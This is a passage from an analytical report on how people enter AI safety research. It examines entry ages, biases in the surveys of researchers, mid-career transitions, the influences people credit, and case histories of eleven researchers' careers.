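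The answer probably also depends on the work. Irving invites complexity theorists to work on alignment, and people usually acquire that expertise through a doctorate. For policy posts, some of the leaders surveyed by 80,000 Hours thought one to three years of general policy experience would be plenty. Some people also enter the field before finishing a PhD. One respondent to MATS's 2024 alumni survey was about to join a safety team at Anthropic and planned to pause a doctorate "for the foreseeable future".

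## Age and career stage at entry

Most AI safety researchers seem to enter the field in their twenties, but few available figures measure age at entry directly. Surveys usually record respondents' age at the time of the survey instead. Entry could mean a person's first serious encounter with the arguments about AI risk, their first programme, or their first paid safety job.

Someone might read a book about AI risk at 19, join a mentored programme at 26, start a paid safety job at 27 and fill in a survey at 31, and a source could accurately report any of these ages. If an early survey reported 31 and a later programme reported 26, a reader might conclude that newcomers were getting younger, even though both ages could describe the same person. The time between these events also varies widely. More than seven years passed between Marius Hobbhahn's first contact with the subject and his place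 at MATS, whereas a student who first hears of it in an introductory course may apply to a programme within months.

In a career survey, Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) asked about age at first contact. Programmes know their fellows' ages, but a fellow may have already taken other programmes. Age at the first paid safety job is the hardest to find, because employers don't seem to publish it. Age when surveyed is the easiest to collect, but the average rises as people stay in the field, even if the age of newcomers doesn't change.

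### The AE Studio survey of 2024

In *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey*, Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop (2024) describe about 125 technical alignment researchers who filled in an online form. All three work at AE Studio, a for-profit company with its own interest in neglected approaches to alignment. They found nearly all their respondents by posting on LessWrong, and the company gave $40 to an AI safety organisation for each eligible respondent.

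Most respondents were under 30, though the write-up doesn't give the exact share. About 40% had been involved in the field for two years or more. About 18% (some 22 people) described themselves as leading or helping to lead an alignment organisation. Respondents who named an employer came from about two dozen organisations, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research as well as training programmes such as MATS and AI Safety Camp. The list includes any organisation named by at least one respondent.

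These are ages at the time of the survey. But about 60% of respondents had been involved for less than two years, so most were close to the age at which they got involved. Involvement may have started well before a first job.

AE Studio also ran a companion survey of about 250 people in effective altruism, again by posting on forums. Most of those respondents were over 30, so recruiting on forums doesn't always produce a young sample.

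A commenter on LessWrong doubted that the alignment sample represented the field. The commenter had started the survey but gave up because it was long, and expected many established researchers to do the same or to ignore a survey from a company they had never heard of. The commenter thought the remaining respondents would be more junior, less involved and often not fully employed in the field, and that the "leaders" among them would mostly run small, poorly funded groups. The commenter called this speculation based on a quick skim, and added that such people were still worth surveying.

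The survey team replied that about 80% of the sample had some kind of funding for their work and about 75% had been doing it for more than a year. They also pointed to the list of organisations. They argued that because the form took about 15 minutes, a $40 donation valued respondents' time at $160 an hour, which should have appealed even to busy people who care about the cause.

The donations roughly confirm the figure for funding. AE Studio donated $40 for each eligible respondent, meaning anyone with a current grant. It gave $3,720 in total, so 93 people were eligible, or about three-quarters of the sample. Some of them worked only part time. Of the 93 donations, 37 went to AI Safety Camp and 26 to MATS. If people tend to support programmes they have attended, the sample may have included many recent participants, but a choice of charity is weak evidence of that.

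Much of the objection could also hold even if the reply is accurate. If 75% had more than a year's experience and 40% had at least two years', then about 35% had between one and two years', and a person living on a grant 18 months into the work is still junior.

One rough test is to compare the sample with how fast the field has been growing. Kidd told The Cognitive Revolution that it grows by about 25% a year, citing an estimate posted on LessWrong. If nobody ever left, the share of people with less than two years in the field would be:

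1 − 1/1.25² = 36%

The survey's figure is about 60%. Departures raise the expected share, because newcomers replace people who leave as well as adding to the total. If a fifth of researchers left each year and the field still grew by 25%, newcomers would make up 1 − (0.8/1.25)², or about 59%. So the survey could be accurate if turnover is that high, or if growth before 2024 was faster than Kidd's figure. Otherwise the sample over-represented newcomers, as the commenter suspected.

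Neither side could settle the matter, because nobody knows how many researchers saw the post without responding, or how old they were. The exchange also doesn't show how many respondents worked on alignment full time.

### How recruitment changes the answer

In January 2026 Kidd said that the median MATS fellow was 27. The youngest was 18, the minimum age MATS can accept, and the oldest in the latest cohort was "like 55, 60". He said ages clustered near the median, with a long tail of older fellows. These are rough figures from a conversation, and he didn't say which cohorts the median covered.

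The median is for age at MATS. Some fellows may have been younger when they joined their first programme, since Kidd encourages applicants to try other programmes too. Age at first job is probably a little higher than the median, because the main programme lasts three months and about three-quarters of fellows continue for another six months or more. Someone who starts at 27, takes the extension and then finds work would be about 28.

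The median age of 27 also means that half the MATS fellows were at least that old, so many had been out of college for several years. That median fits the staged account's prediction of young entrants. But MATS's figures exclude people who enter the field by other routes, such as a 38-year-old engineer who transfers to a frontier lab's safety team, so they can't show that older people rarely take those routes.

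*Expert Survey* (O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues, 2025) reached people at a later career stage. It asked researchers which technical work on AI reliability and security deserved funding. Between December 2024 and February 2025, the team invited 515 people, most of whom had written key papers. Fifty-three responded, about 10%, and 43 of those answered questions about themselves. Roughly half were academics, from doctoral students to professors. The most common length of experience was 5 to 10 years, followed by 3 to 5, more than 10, and lastly fewer than 3.

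O'Brien and colleagues asked people how long they had worked in their primary area of expertise, counting postgraduate study, but did not ask their age. For most respondents that area was machine learning or computer science, so someone who had studied machine learning for eight years and recently moved to safety would answer "5–10 years". The answers therefore show how far people were into their careers but not when they entered safety. The method also excluded most beginners, because they have not yet written a key paper.

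Bo and colleagues asked about experience in AI safety and ethics specifically, and their respondents had less of it. Thirty-one of the 93 reported one or two years, and only six reported ten or more. The median was four years. The published mean of 4.4 is slightly too low because it counts everyone in the "10+" group as having exactly ten years. Recruiting at a conference would tend to favor people who had been in the field long enough to have work to present.

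The way a survey recruits respondents can have a large effect on the ages it reports. In a hypothetical field of 1,000 researchers, half of them under 30, a forum post might draw replies from 20% of the younger half and 5% of the older half. The sample would then contain 100 younger people and 25 older ones, so 80% of it would be under 30. If invitations to published authors in the same field drew replies from 5% of the younger half and 20% of the older half, only 20% of that sample would be under 30.

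In *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025), a survey about whether AI could have experiences, 541 AI researchers gave their ages. About 9% were 25 or younger, 60% were 26 to 35, 21% were 36 to 45, and 11% were older. If ages were evenly spread within the 26–35 band, about a third of them would be under 30, compared with more than half of AE Studio's respondents. Alignment researchers may well be younger than AI researchers as a whole, but some of the difference could come from how the two surveys recruited respondents.

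| Source | People | Group | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Berg and colleagues | About 125 | Alignment researchers who saw a LessWrong post | Age when surveyed | Majority under 30 |
| The Cognitive Revolution | Not given | MATS fellows | Age at the programme | Median 27 |
| O'Brien and colleagues | 43 | Mainly authors of key papers | Years in main area of expertise | 5–10 commonest |
| Bo and colleagues | 93 | Safety and ethics researchers, many from a conference | Years in safety or ethics | Median 4 |
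| *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* | 541 | AI researchers in general | Age when surveyed | 68% aged 35 or under |

### Estimating age from public records

CVs and staff pages rarely give a date of birth, so anyone studying careers from public records has to estimate ages. Vael Gates's interviews with 97 AI researchers in February and March 2022 show the usual method. The analysis assumed that people finish their first degree at 22 and counted forward:

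estimated age = 22 + (current year − year of graduation)

This gave an age for 95 of the 97 people. The median was 30 and the mean 31, and ages ranged from 19 to 56. The 19-year-old was presumably a student due to graduate three years later.

Gates selected 92 of the interviewees from submissions to two large machine-learning conferences in 2021, and the other five came from recommendations. Only 41% of the interviewees had heard of AI alignment. The group's median age therefore describes people who publish in machine learning rather than safety researchers, but it illustrates how the method works.

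The method underestimates the age of people who studied late. Suppose a nurse starts university at 30, graduates in 2018 at 34 and joins a safety organisation in 2024 at 40. The formula assumes she graduated at 22 and adds the six years since then, which puts her age at entry at 28. This is 12 years too low, and any later estimate of her age would be off by the same amount. A researcher looking for people who entered after 35 would miss her, and would probably class her as a typical young entrant.

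Errors in the other direction are smaller. Someone who graduates at 19 will look three years too old, but a late student can look 10 or 20 years too young. The average will therefore tend to be too low in any group with many late students, and career changers are especially likely to be late students. A similar problem arises when someone returns to university and lists only the second degree. Checking for earlier jobs helps catch these errors. If the nurse's profile shows a hospital post from 2006, she can't have been 28 in 2024, because she would have started that job at 10.

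The analysis of Gates's interviews also estimated experience by counting the years since each person began a doctorate. The median was six years, but the measure covered only 81 people because it excluded anyone who had never started a PhD. That would be a serious omission in a study of AI safety researchers, many of whom don't have a PhD.

### Mid-career and late entry

There is little evidence of people entering safety research after 40. The clearest is Kidd's remark about a MATS fellow in their late fifties, since MATS is a research programme and the remark was about age. He didn't say how many fellows were over 35 or 40, and a median age of 27 could mean a handful or a fifth of the cohort were. Other records, such as the biographies of IAPS fellows, describe careers but don't give ages.

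Advisers to experienced professionals see more of these people. Successif, an organisation that helps them move into work on AI risk, has held more than 400 sessions with over 200 mid-career and senior professionals. Successif's *Challenges from Career Transitions and What To Expect From Advising* describes four people who received offers:

- a school principal, as a research manager at an AI governance think tank
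- a consultant, as a research manager at a technical organisation
- an engineer, in communications at a technical organisation
- a digital designer, as a project director at an alignment organisation

All four were moving into management or communications. Research managers support researchers and may influence what they do, but research is usually not the main part of their job. Successif says other clients keep the same occupation, such as machine-learning engineer, and only change employer. Some of these clients might count as safety researchers. Successif doesn't give ages or say how many clients found work.

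*From comfort zone to frontiers of impact* describes one man's late-career move into AI safety in detail. He estimates that he spent about 740 hours on the move between late 2023 and December 2024, or roughly 13 hours a week. He had a job with a reduced workload, a supportive family, and money for courses and travel. According to *Update from comfort zone to frontiers of impact*, he became operations director at MATS in June 2025. His interest in AI had begun in conversations with his son. Another man, who had two young daughters and a full-time job, applied for ten positions without getting an interview and found work as a research manager at MATS after 18 months. Both men entered the field late, but neither became a researcher.

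Successif's *Join our AI program* argues that if dangerous AI might arrive soon, the field needs professionals who can start without years of study. This argument is more convincing for management or policy than for technical research, where a newcomer may still need to learn machine learning.

Experienced people report that their records don't count for much. The 18 professionals in *New talent is coming to AI safety* had worked for about 15 years on average, which would make someone who started at 22 about 37, and some had worked for more than 30. One had gone through eight selection stages over eight months for a job managing a small team. Another, with about 15 years in digital products, found that organisations couldn't think how to use those skills. Five people on the hiring side described screening questions that favoured applicants who had attended the community's events, joined its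 programmes and learned its vocabulary. A 24-year-old from a student group might pass more easily than a 45-year-old civil servant. Most of the 18 wanted roles other than research, so researchers' experiences may differ.

No one has published a success rate for mid-career moves into AI safety. *Advice to pivot into AI safety is likely miscalibrated* argues that without such data, and without knowing how strong the candidates were, nobody can tell whether encouraging these moves does good. Someone who cares deeply about working on the problem directly can still reasonably make an attempt that will probably fail. High Impact Professionals, which advises experienced people on a range of causes, estimates that it supported more than 50 career changes in 2025, but doesn't report how many were into AI safety. It also removed a few changes from its earlier totals because they had never happened,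 so counts of successes need to be checked later.

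## First contact with the field and what influenced the choice

Two surveys by Open Philanthropy, the funder now called Coefficient Giving, provide the most detailed evidence for testing the community account. They asked people in 2020 and 2023 what had shaped their careers. Respondents in 2020 had typically encountered the community's ideas by about age 20. Those in 2023 credited student groups, careers advice and writing far more often than courses or mentored programmes. But the funder found many respondents through the same community, so the surveys can't show how many researchers entered the field without it.

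### Whom the funder asked

Eli Rose designed the 2020 survey with a colleague, Claire Zabel, and published the results as a series, *Open Phil EA/LT Survey 2020* (2021), which opens with *Introduction & Takeaways*. Open Philanthropy invited 242 people, paid each $200 for probably about three hours' work, and received 217 replies. Because about 90% replied, non-response is a much smaller problem than in the alumni surveys and matters less than the choice of whom to invite.

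Open Philanthropy wanted respondents who were doing or considering longtermist work (work to improve the long-run future) and whose careers it expected to do a lot of good. Advisers in fields such as AI safety, biosecurity and community-building suggested names, and Zabel then applied her own judgement. As a rough test, the advisers asked themselves whether they would give up a $150,000 donation to their second-favourite organisation to prevent a candidate from being barred from the field. Some advisers worked for organisations that the survey asked about.

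Invitees also had to know effective altruism's ideas well enough, or be close enough to someone in the community, that a long personal questionnaire wouldn't seem strange. An engineer who had transferred to a lab's safety team without such ties would probably not have been invited. Contact with the community was close to a condition of taking part, so the results can't be used to estimate how common such contact is among researchers. They are better evidence of how people with these ties first encountered the ideas and what they credit for their careers.

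Rose reports that 61% of respondents had studied at one of the world's top 15 universities and 39% had or were working on a doctorate. Rose sorted respondents by their likely future work, with separate groups for technical AI research, AI policy and other AI work, but the published results on influences combine these groups with people in other causes.

The 2023 survey had 329 respondents, including staff of AI companies and of technical and policy organisations, promising people early in their careers, and people who ran programmes and events. Some were not yet working on catastrophic risks but seemed likely to. Asya Bergal, who describes the survey in *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* (2026), says her team found respondents ad hoc, partly through organisations that do capacity-building, her term for fieldbuilding. She doesn't give a response rate or separate figures for AI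 safety researchers.

### When and how people first met the ideas

The median respondent to the 2020 survey had first heard of effective altruism or related ideas at the age of 20, and 27% had heard of them by 18. The median year of first contact was 2015. The related ideas included rationalist writing and Nick Bostrom's work on catastrophic risks, but also charity and global poverty. A student who read Peter Singer on famine relief at 19 and met the arguments about AI at 24 might count as having made contact at 19. The survey therefore dates some people's first contact with AI safety too early.

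The most common route was personal contact, such as a friend or relative who explained the ideas, which roughly a quarter of respondents reported. Another person played some part in 79 of the 217 cases (36%), for instance by recommending a book. No single person had introduced more than two respondents. About 4% had met the ideas in a class, nearly always a philosophy class, and only one respondent mentioned a computer science class.

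Open Philanthropy estimated that two to four years often passed between someone first hearing of the ideas and becoming involved in a way that would lead an adviser to recommend them. This is the survey's closest measure of the time from first contact to safety work, but it probably understates that time, because a survey taken in 2020 could not include someone who heard of the ideas in 2017 and needed six years to become involved. The endpoint also depends on reputation, since someone could do safety research for a year before an adviser noticed, or impress an adviser while still a student.

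Bergal gives a shorter figure for recent entrants. When a commenter on her essay asked whether recruiting new people still made sense if very powerful AI might arrive soon, she replied that the time between people "getting engaged and doing useful work" is often less than a year, even for some university students. This is consistent with the earlier estimate, because people can get engaged long after they first hear of the field. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, for example, told her that he found LessWrong after reading *Harry Potter* fan fiction at 14. He took his first safety internships only after university, though his entry was quick from then on.

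### What respondents credited

In 2020, Open Philanthropy asked about influences in two ways. Respondents first listed anything since their early teens that had increased the good they expected to do, compared with peers of similar ability and background, and picked the four most important. Later they rated how much each item on a list of 34 organisations, writings and meeting places had helped or hindered them.

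The rankings depended heavily on the method. When people answered unprompted, local and student groups came first or tied for first with 80,000 Hours. When they worked from the list, these groups came fourth or seventh, depending on the measure. Open Philanthropy itself rose from 13th or 15th place to first or second once respondents saw its name. Its staff could see who had written each answer, and some respondents may have hoped for a grant.

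Rose lists some influences that scored well however the question was asked: 80,000 Hours, the Centre for Effective Altruism, the groups, Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, and the writings of Bostrom, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Singer. Items associated with the rationalists drew negative responses more often than others, though some still had a large positive effect overall.

Only 38% of the 867 unprompted answers about what had mattered most named a specific organisation, person, piece of writing or group. Among these, organisations received about 40% of the credit, people the respondent had dealt with 30%, writing 15% and groups 10%. The other answers included a supportive family, an altruistic temperament and looser mentions of the effective altruism community. About half of all the answers had a clear connection to the community or its ideas, although the respondents had been chosen for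 their ties to it.

University groups received most of the credit that respondents gave to groups. Rose calculates that four of the 66 groups mentioned, those at Oxford, Cambridge, Stanford and Harvard, received 44% of that credit. These four had existed longer than many others, and their universities were already heavily represented in the sample.

In 2023 the funder again asked people to name their top four influences without prompting, this time on their current career path. Bergal's table of common answers includes the following.

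| Influence | Respondents naming it (of 329) | Share |
|---|---|---|
| University groups | 82 | 25% |
| 80,000 Hours | 66 | 20% |
| Effective Altruism Global conferences | 38 | 12% |
| Yudkowsky's writing | 37 | 11% |
| William MacAskill's writing | 17 | 5% |
| Singer's writing | 14 | 4% |
| Bostrom's writing | 12 | 4% |
| Toby Ord's writing | 12 | 4% |
| Redwood Research's bootcamps | 7 | 2% |
| MATS | 6 | 2% |
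| AGI Safety Fundamentals, online | 5 | 2% |

Writing ranks higher when mentions of individual authors and blogs are combined. The five authors in the table, together with the blogger Scott Alexander and the blog Cold Takes, received 106 mentions, more than the university groups did, though one person could name several authors.

Respondents mentioned courses and mentored programmes much less often. AGI Safety Fundamentals (an early form of BlueDot's course), MATS and Redwood's bootcamps together received 18 mentions, from at most 5% of respondents. This counts against the idea that courses first drew people into the field in those years. It is weaker evidence about how many people took part in these programmes, because someone could attend MATS and still think that four other things mattered more. The programmes were also new. Bergal says the survey mostly captured effects from 2020 to 2022,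 when MATS had barely started.

### The argument for large effects

Bergal uses these results to argue that more people should work on capacity-building. She reasons that someone who quickly persuades an equally talented friend to spend a career on AI safety has nearly doubled what they could have contributed alone. This argument works only if people can reliably change each other's careers. In 2023, 60% of survey respondents named at least one programme or organisation that her team was funding among their top four influences. She takes this, together with the life stories she collected, as evidence that past work had "large and predictable effects" on people now in AI safety. She concludes that many people safety organisations are hiring for technical and policy jobs would do more good by founding or joining capacity-building organisations.

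80,000 Hours cites this figure in its career review, *AI safety fieldbuilding*, and describes the respondents as people "in the field", although the sample included some who were only likely to enter it. 80,000 Hours is itself one of the projects that respondents credited, and a fifth of them named it.

The 60% is a share of people, and the corresponding share of influences could be much smaller. If every respondent listed four influences, and the 60% who named a funded project each named only one, such projects would make up 15% of all the influences listed. The true share could be higher, because some people named two or three, but most of the listed influences could still have had nothing to do with the funder.

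### Memory, selection and cause

Respondents had to recall what had influenced them several years earlier, and their answers weren't always consistent. Open Philanthropy looked closely at 50 of the 2020 questionnaires and found that about a fifth of these respondents had named an organisation, piece of writing or meeting place among their top four influences, but later chose something else over it from the list. People may also overestimate how sympathetic they were to the ideas when they were younger, or give a dramatic retreat more weight than two years of gradual reading.

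The choice of respondents probably matters more than faulty memory. A funder tends to know the people who have passed through projects it pays for, and if those projects also suggest names for the survey, the results will favor them. Bergal acknowledges that the answers may be unrepresentative and that people may have thought of projects funded by Coefficient Giving because it was the one asking. Her team tries to correct for some of these effects when it uses the data, but the published table gives simple counts.

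A 2021 survey of people interested in the field, run by the group AI Safety Support, shows how strong this effect can be. In a comment on *Analysis of AI Safety surveys for field-building insights*, someone who had worked on the survey estimated that half the respondents came from the audience of Rob Miles, who makes videos about AI safety. If the survey had included a question about how people first heard of AI risk, his videos would surely have ranked near the top.

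Both of the funder's surveys also lack a comparison group. Rose calls the 2020 results "primarily data about success stories", which capture little about people who started towards this work and turned away, or found the community off-putting. Neither survey could reach members of university effective altruism clubs who drifted into other careers. One commenter on *Most students who would agree with EA ideas haven't heard of EA yet* had the impression that most members do this, and called the conversion rate "shockingly low".

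As with courses, some group members would have entered the field anyway. If ten members of a student group go into AI safety, all ten may sincerely name the group as a top influence. If eight of them would have found another way in, the group added two careers. Keen students are also the most likely to join and run such groups, and Rose notes that a fair number of respondents had founded or organised the groups they credited. Some of them must have been interested before their group existed, although running it could have deepened their interest. Following students who narrowly missed a place on a retreat or fellowship would give a better estimate of what these efforts add.

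Some of the people whose accounts Bergal uses describe effects on timing. Catherine Brewer guessed that having people around her at Oxford who already thought about AI safety made her take it seriously about six months sooner, which led her to a summer fellowship. Julian Hazell, who works on AI governance at Coefficient Giving, credits a grant and a fellowship with speeding up his start but thinks he would probably have got there anyway. Adam Kaufman of Redwood Research, by contrast, said that being around people who planned careers in AI safety was probably necessary for him to consider one himself. A survey table could count all of these influences the same, without distinguishing those that affected timing from those that may have been necessary.

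Bergal describes the nine main life stories as somewhat "cherry-picked" and meant to give a flavour of the data. Only about four of the nine people do or lead safety research, and two of the others work for the funder. Several of the stories are lightly edited AI-written summaries, followed by the person's own account of what mattered most.

Surveys of AI experts also leave cause and effect unclear. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) reports that the experts least concerned about catastrophe were also the least familiar with ideas from AI safety. The analysis of older surveys found that machine-learning researchers who had thought more about human-level AI were more worried about it. Reading the arguments may have made people worried, or those who were already worried may have sought out the arguments.

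It still seems unlikely that the student groups and programmes had no effect. If one in five of the roughly 200 people behind the 60% figure would otherwise have done something else, that is about 40 careers. The evidence for "large" effects is therefore reasonable, though loose. The case for "predictable" effects is weaker, because it depends on how often people attend the same retreat or reading group and don't enter the field, which a survey of people who did enter can't measure.

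Several of Bergal's critics accepted that capacity-building changes careers but doubted that the changes were good. One argued that DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic were loosely products of earlier efforts to recruit people to reduce catastrophic risks, so those efforts may have done more harm than good by speeding up AI. Bergal answered that anyone who attributes the companies to those efforts should also credit the efforts with the wider movement concerned about catastrophic risk. She thinks the world would have been worse prepared without that movement, and that any speeding up will be smaller in future because AI now attracts so much money and interest on its own.

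### Newer entrants

The ways people first hear of an idea can change quickly. Only about 2% of Open Philanthropy's 2020 respondents first encountered the ideas through a podcast. Rethink Priorities' *EA Survey 2020*, a much larger survey open to the whole effective altruism community, found that podcasts had introduced 15.2% of those who got involved in 2020. Most of them credited the podcaster Sam Harris. Open Philanthropy missed this rise because most of its respondents had got involved earlier. Its 2023 results could likewise be out of date for people who entered the field after ChatGPT appeared in November 2022.

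Bergal thinks that before 2023, many more of the people doing valuable work in AI safety came to it through effective altruism, whereas now people more often encounter AI safety directly. She still expects groups, writing and events to matter, and points to recent work for wide audiences, such as the scenario *AI 2027* and the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. She gives no figures for either claim. 80,000 Hours attributes some of the field's growth to the surge of interest that followed advanced language models, but believes the field would have grown much less without active recruitment.

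The interviews in *New talent is coming to AI safety* support the idea that some people now enter the field because of news coverage. Five interviewees said public debate about AI risk was reaching professionals well outside the community, at a time when cuts in government, nonprofits and large technology companies had put experienced people on the job market. The professionals trying to enter mentioned several motives: fear of catastrophe, a wish to use their experience on something important, and a sense of responsibility that came with parenthood or with working close to the technology. The interviews show that news can make people want to join, but they are weak evidence about how current researchers arrived, because few of these professionals were seeking research jobs.

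Even rough counts seem to be missing for researchers who became concerned while building language models or who first heard the arguments in a computer science course. Both routes are plausible. An engineer at a frontier lab, for example, can now see a model misbehave at work without having read a book about what future systems might do. The 2020 and 2023 surveys would have missed most such people because Open Philanthropy looked for respondents among people and organisations it already knew.

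Student groups remain active, though many now concern AI safety itself. Khire, yix and colleagues, in *Georgia Tech AI Safety Initiative Retrospective 2025-2026*, report that at least 15 members of their group found AI safety roles that academic year, which they call an outlier. They advise other groups to seek out promising people in their introductory fellowships and invest heavily in them. A student who joins in September and has a safety role by the following summer has entered the field through a community, as the community account predicts, but may have had less than a year of contact with it and none with effective altruism.

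## Individual careers set against the staged order

*How to become an AI safety researcher* (2022) briefly describes how eleven people came to work on AI safety. It came out of a project at Nonlinear, an organisation in the effective altruism community. The eleven worked in a variety of organisations, roles and subfields. The post doesn't explain how the interviewer found them, but it warns that they are not a random sample and that readers should allow for survivorship bias.

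All eleven had studied at least one scientific or technical subject at college, most often computer science or mathematics. All were familiar with effective altruism or the rationalist community, and most were active in at least one. Many had taken a programme for early-career researchers, such as those at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) and Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI). Three had dropped out of a doctorate, and almost all the others had finished or were working on one. The individual histories mention only two people who dropped out, so they omit at least one detail the interviewer knew.

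One of the eleven, Vael Gates, said they should not be considered an AI safety researcher. Gates was then a postdoctoral researcher at Stanford, working on projects that combined AI safety with social science. They expected to contribute mainly through community-building.

Readers of the post doubted that so many safety researchers had started doctorates. Using staff pages and LinkedIn, one commenter found that one in eight research staff at Redwood Research, five of 11 at MIRI and half at the Alignment Research Center had started a PhD. Another commenter had surveyed Anthropic's technical staff and found that 12 of 24 had PhDs: nine in physics, two in philosophy, one in biology and none in machine learning. The eleven researchers in the post therefore seem to lean towards academia.

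### Coding the eleven careers

None of the histories mentions an introductory safety course. If the staged order requires one, nobody fits it. That would be a harsh test, because several of the eleven entered the field years before such courses were common. The table therefore uses a shorter order of first contact, then a programme, then safety work, and applies these rules:

- First contact is the earliest point at which the history mentions AI risk. If it never gives one, the table uses the first idea or advice that pointed the person towards AI.
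- A programme is a fellowship, internship or similar placement at an organisation that works on AI risk. A workshop does not count.
- Safety work is a job, grant or doctorate outside a programme. The post rarely gives thesis topics, so a doctorate counts if the person turned to safety before or during it.
- Other jobs and degrees can come in between without breaking the order.
- Anything the history doesn't mention counts as absent.

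| Person | First contact | Study | Earlier work | Programme | First safety work | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| John Wentworth | In college | First degree | Data scientist, five years | MIRI summer fellowship | Grant for independent research | Fits |
| Alex Turner | *Superintelligence*, during doctorate | Doctorate in AI | None | CHAI internship | Rest of doctorate | Fits |
| Vael Gates | Through CHAI, during doctorate | Psychology, then neuroscience doctorate | None | None | Postdoctoral research | Skipped programme |
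| Justin Shovelain | Online reading, about 2003 | Computer science, maths, physics; left doctorate | None | Singularity Institute fellowship | Technical safety research | Fits |
| William Saunders | Rationalist reading in college | Master's in computer science | Google, 18 months | MIRI summer fellowship, FHI internship | Ought, after leaving a doctorate | Fits |
| Ondrej Bajgar | A blog article, in college | Maths | IBM Watson | FHI research scholars | Doctorate at Oxford | Fits |
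| Dan Hendrycks | Advice to go into AI, first year of college | Computer science | None | None | Doctorate at Berkeley | Skipped programme |
| Ethan Perez | 80,000 Hours, around college | Computer science | None | None | Later part of doctorate | Skipped programme |
| Stephen Casper | *Superintelligence*, at university | Biology, then statistics and machine learning | None | CHAI internship | Doctorate at MIT | Fits |
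| Scott Emmons | *Superintelligence* and 80,000 Hours | Maths and computer science | None | None | Doctorate at Berkeley | Skipped programme |
| Ramana Kumar | LessWrong, 2008 | Doctorate in computer science | None | None (MIRI workshop) | Grant-funded research | Skipped programme |

Six of the eleven people fit the shortened order, five skipped the programme, and nobody took the stages out of order. Without Gates, six fit the shortened order and four skipped the programme.

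Kumar could be classified either way. He applied to a MIRI workshop while trying to get into alignment research, met many people there and later collaborated with some of them. One collaboration won a grant from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks. DeepMind, which was then setting up its safety team, already knew of him as a possible recruit and hired him in its second round. A workshop isn't a research placement, so under the rules he counts as having skipped the programme. But it introduced him to people who then saw his work, which is much of what employers say they value in programmes. If the workshop counts as a programme, seven people fit the staged order and four skipped a stage.

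The lack of reversals is weak evidence for the staged account. People can't work on a problem they have never heard of, so without the course the only possible reversal is taking a programme after starting safety work. The numbers are also small. Even if the eleven were a random sample, a count of six would be compatible with a true share from about 23% to 83%.

All five people who skipped the programme did a doctorate. Gates, Perez and Kumar turned towards safety during theirs. Emmons was already interested in safety before starting, and Hendrycks was already interested in AI. A doctorate provides a supervisor and time for research, two of the main things a programme offers. The three people with earlier jobs outside the field (Wentworth, Saunders and Bajgar) all took a programme before settling into safety work. The sideways account predicts that some people would move straight from an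 ordinary job to a safety job, but nobody in the group did. The sample probably missed people who made that move, since it seems to include none of the engineers Anthropic was hiring from other companies at about that time.

### Wentworth, Turner and Saunders

Three of the eleven have also published something about their own careers or have a staff biography elsewhere, and in each case this second source changes the account of that person's career path.

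John Wentworth knew about AI safety in college but didn't give it much attention. During five years as a data scientist, he became interested in agency, roughly what it means for something to have goals and act on them, though at first he wasn't thinking about AI. According to the interview post, he left his startup job in 2018, the year that *Embedded Agency*, a series of essays resembling his own research, came out. The post also dates his MIRI fellowship to that year and his first grant to that autumn.

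Wentworth's own *How To Get Into Independent Research On Alignment/Agency* gives the same order of events as the interview post but different dates. He left his job in late 2018, tried several things over the next year and got his first grant in late 2019, whereas the interview post implies a gap of a few months at most. He had also been writing on LessWrong and working on agency problems while employed. He guessed that someone with his 2018 background who already knew they wanted to enter the field could do it in a few months.

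Wentworth's account of that year doesn't mention the fellowship and puts much more weight on writing in public. According to a rough model he heard from a manager at the Long-Term Future Fund, which paid for his research, an applicant usually needs an application that shows real understanding of the problem, published work that shows it, or a reference from someone the fund trusts. Wentworth expected most newcomers to rely on published work, since good applications were rare and newcomers had few contacts. So although he fits the staged order in the table, his posts may have done more than the fellowship to get him funded. He never went to graduate school, and he credits much of his insight to subjects such as systems biology and economics, which also fits the sideways account.

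Alex Turner was a second-year doctoral student working on molecules when he decided to change topics. According to the interview post, he read *Superintelligence* in 2017, studied a lot of mathematics, got to know safety researchers and then applied for a CHAI internship. *Swimming Upstream*, which he wrote before the internship began, describes much less preparation. He had accepted that AI risk was a serious problem only weeks before he saw the advertisement, and he had "yet to read a single result in AI safety". CHAI wanted a strong mathematical background and a research proposal. Turner opened a well-known paper listing open problems, picked one and had an idea after about twenty minutes. He then ran experiments to try to break it.

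Turner expected CHAI to reject him and applied mainly to find out what he should work on. He had believed he would have to study for years before he was ready. When CHAI accepted him, he had not yet arranged to leave his research group. His supervisor disagreed with him about the importance of safety measures for more advanced AI, and Turner doubted they would support a change of topic. If he left, he would give up a paid research position with no promise of funding after the summer, and he might have to take on serious debt or abandon the degree.

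Turner asked friends, his university's confidential advisers and safety researchers for advice. He also imagined regretting the switch a year later and looked for reasons why he might. He then found a new supervisor and changed his whole research focus. The programme came before the safety doctorate, as in the staged order, but he did much of his learning afterwards. He later thought he had overdone it. In *Looking back on my alignment PhD* he counts trying to "catch up" with better-known thinkers among his mistakes, and says he didn't realise this until the summer of 2021.

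William Saunders took longer to begin. He read rationalist and effective altruist writing while studying computer science, then did a master's that had little to do with safety but taught him some machine learning. He learned more during a year and a half at Google. He then joined MIRI's summer programme and interned at FHI. He started a doctorate in machine learning but left before writing a thesis and moved to the San Francisco Bay Area to work at Ought, a nonprofit, where he studied ways for people to supervise AI systems on tasks that are hard to check. He joined OpenAI's alignment team in 2021.

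A later staff biography, METR's *William Saunders*, lists his master's degree from the University of Waterloo and his work at Google, Ought and OpenAI, but leaves out both programmes and the unfinished doctorate. Anyone classifying his career from that page would conclude that he was a Google engineer who moved into safety without any training in the field. Studies that rely on staff pages could overcount sideways entrants, because people who have held several good jobs have little reason to list an old internship.

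### More recent entrants

Ryan Kidd's career matches the full staged order most closely, including the course. He dates his physics doctorate at the University of Queensland to 2017–2023 and his time organising the university's effective altruism group to 2018–2021. He went from an early safety course to the MATS pilot. He told Jacob Haimes, host of the podcast *Into AI Safety*, that the pilot had five participants and began with a six-week part-time reading group, followed by about two months of research.

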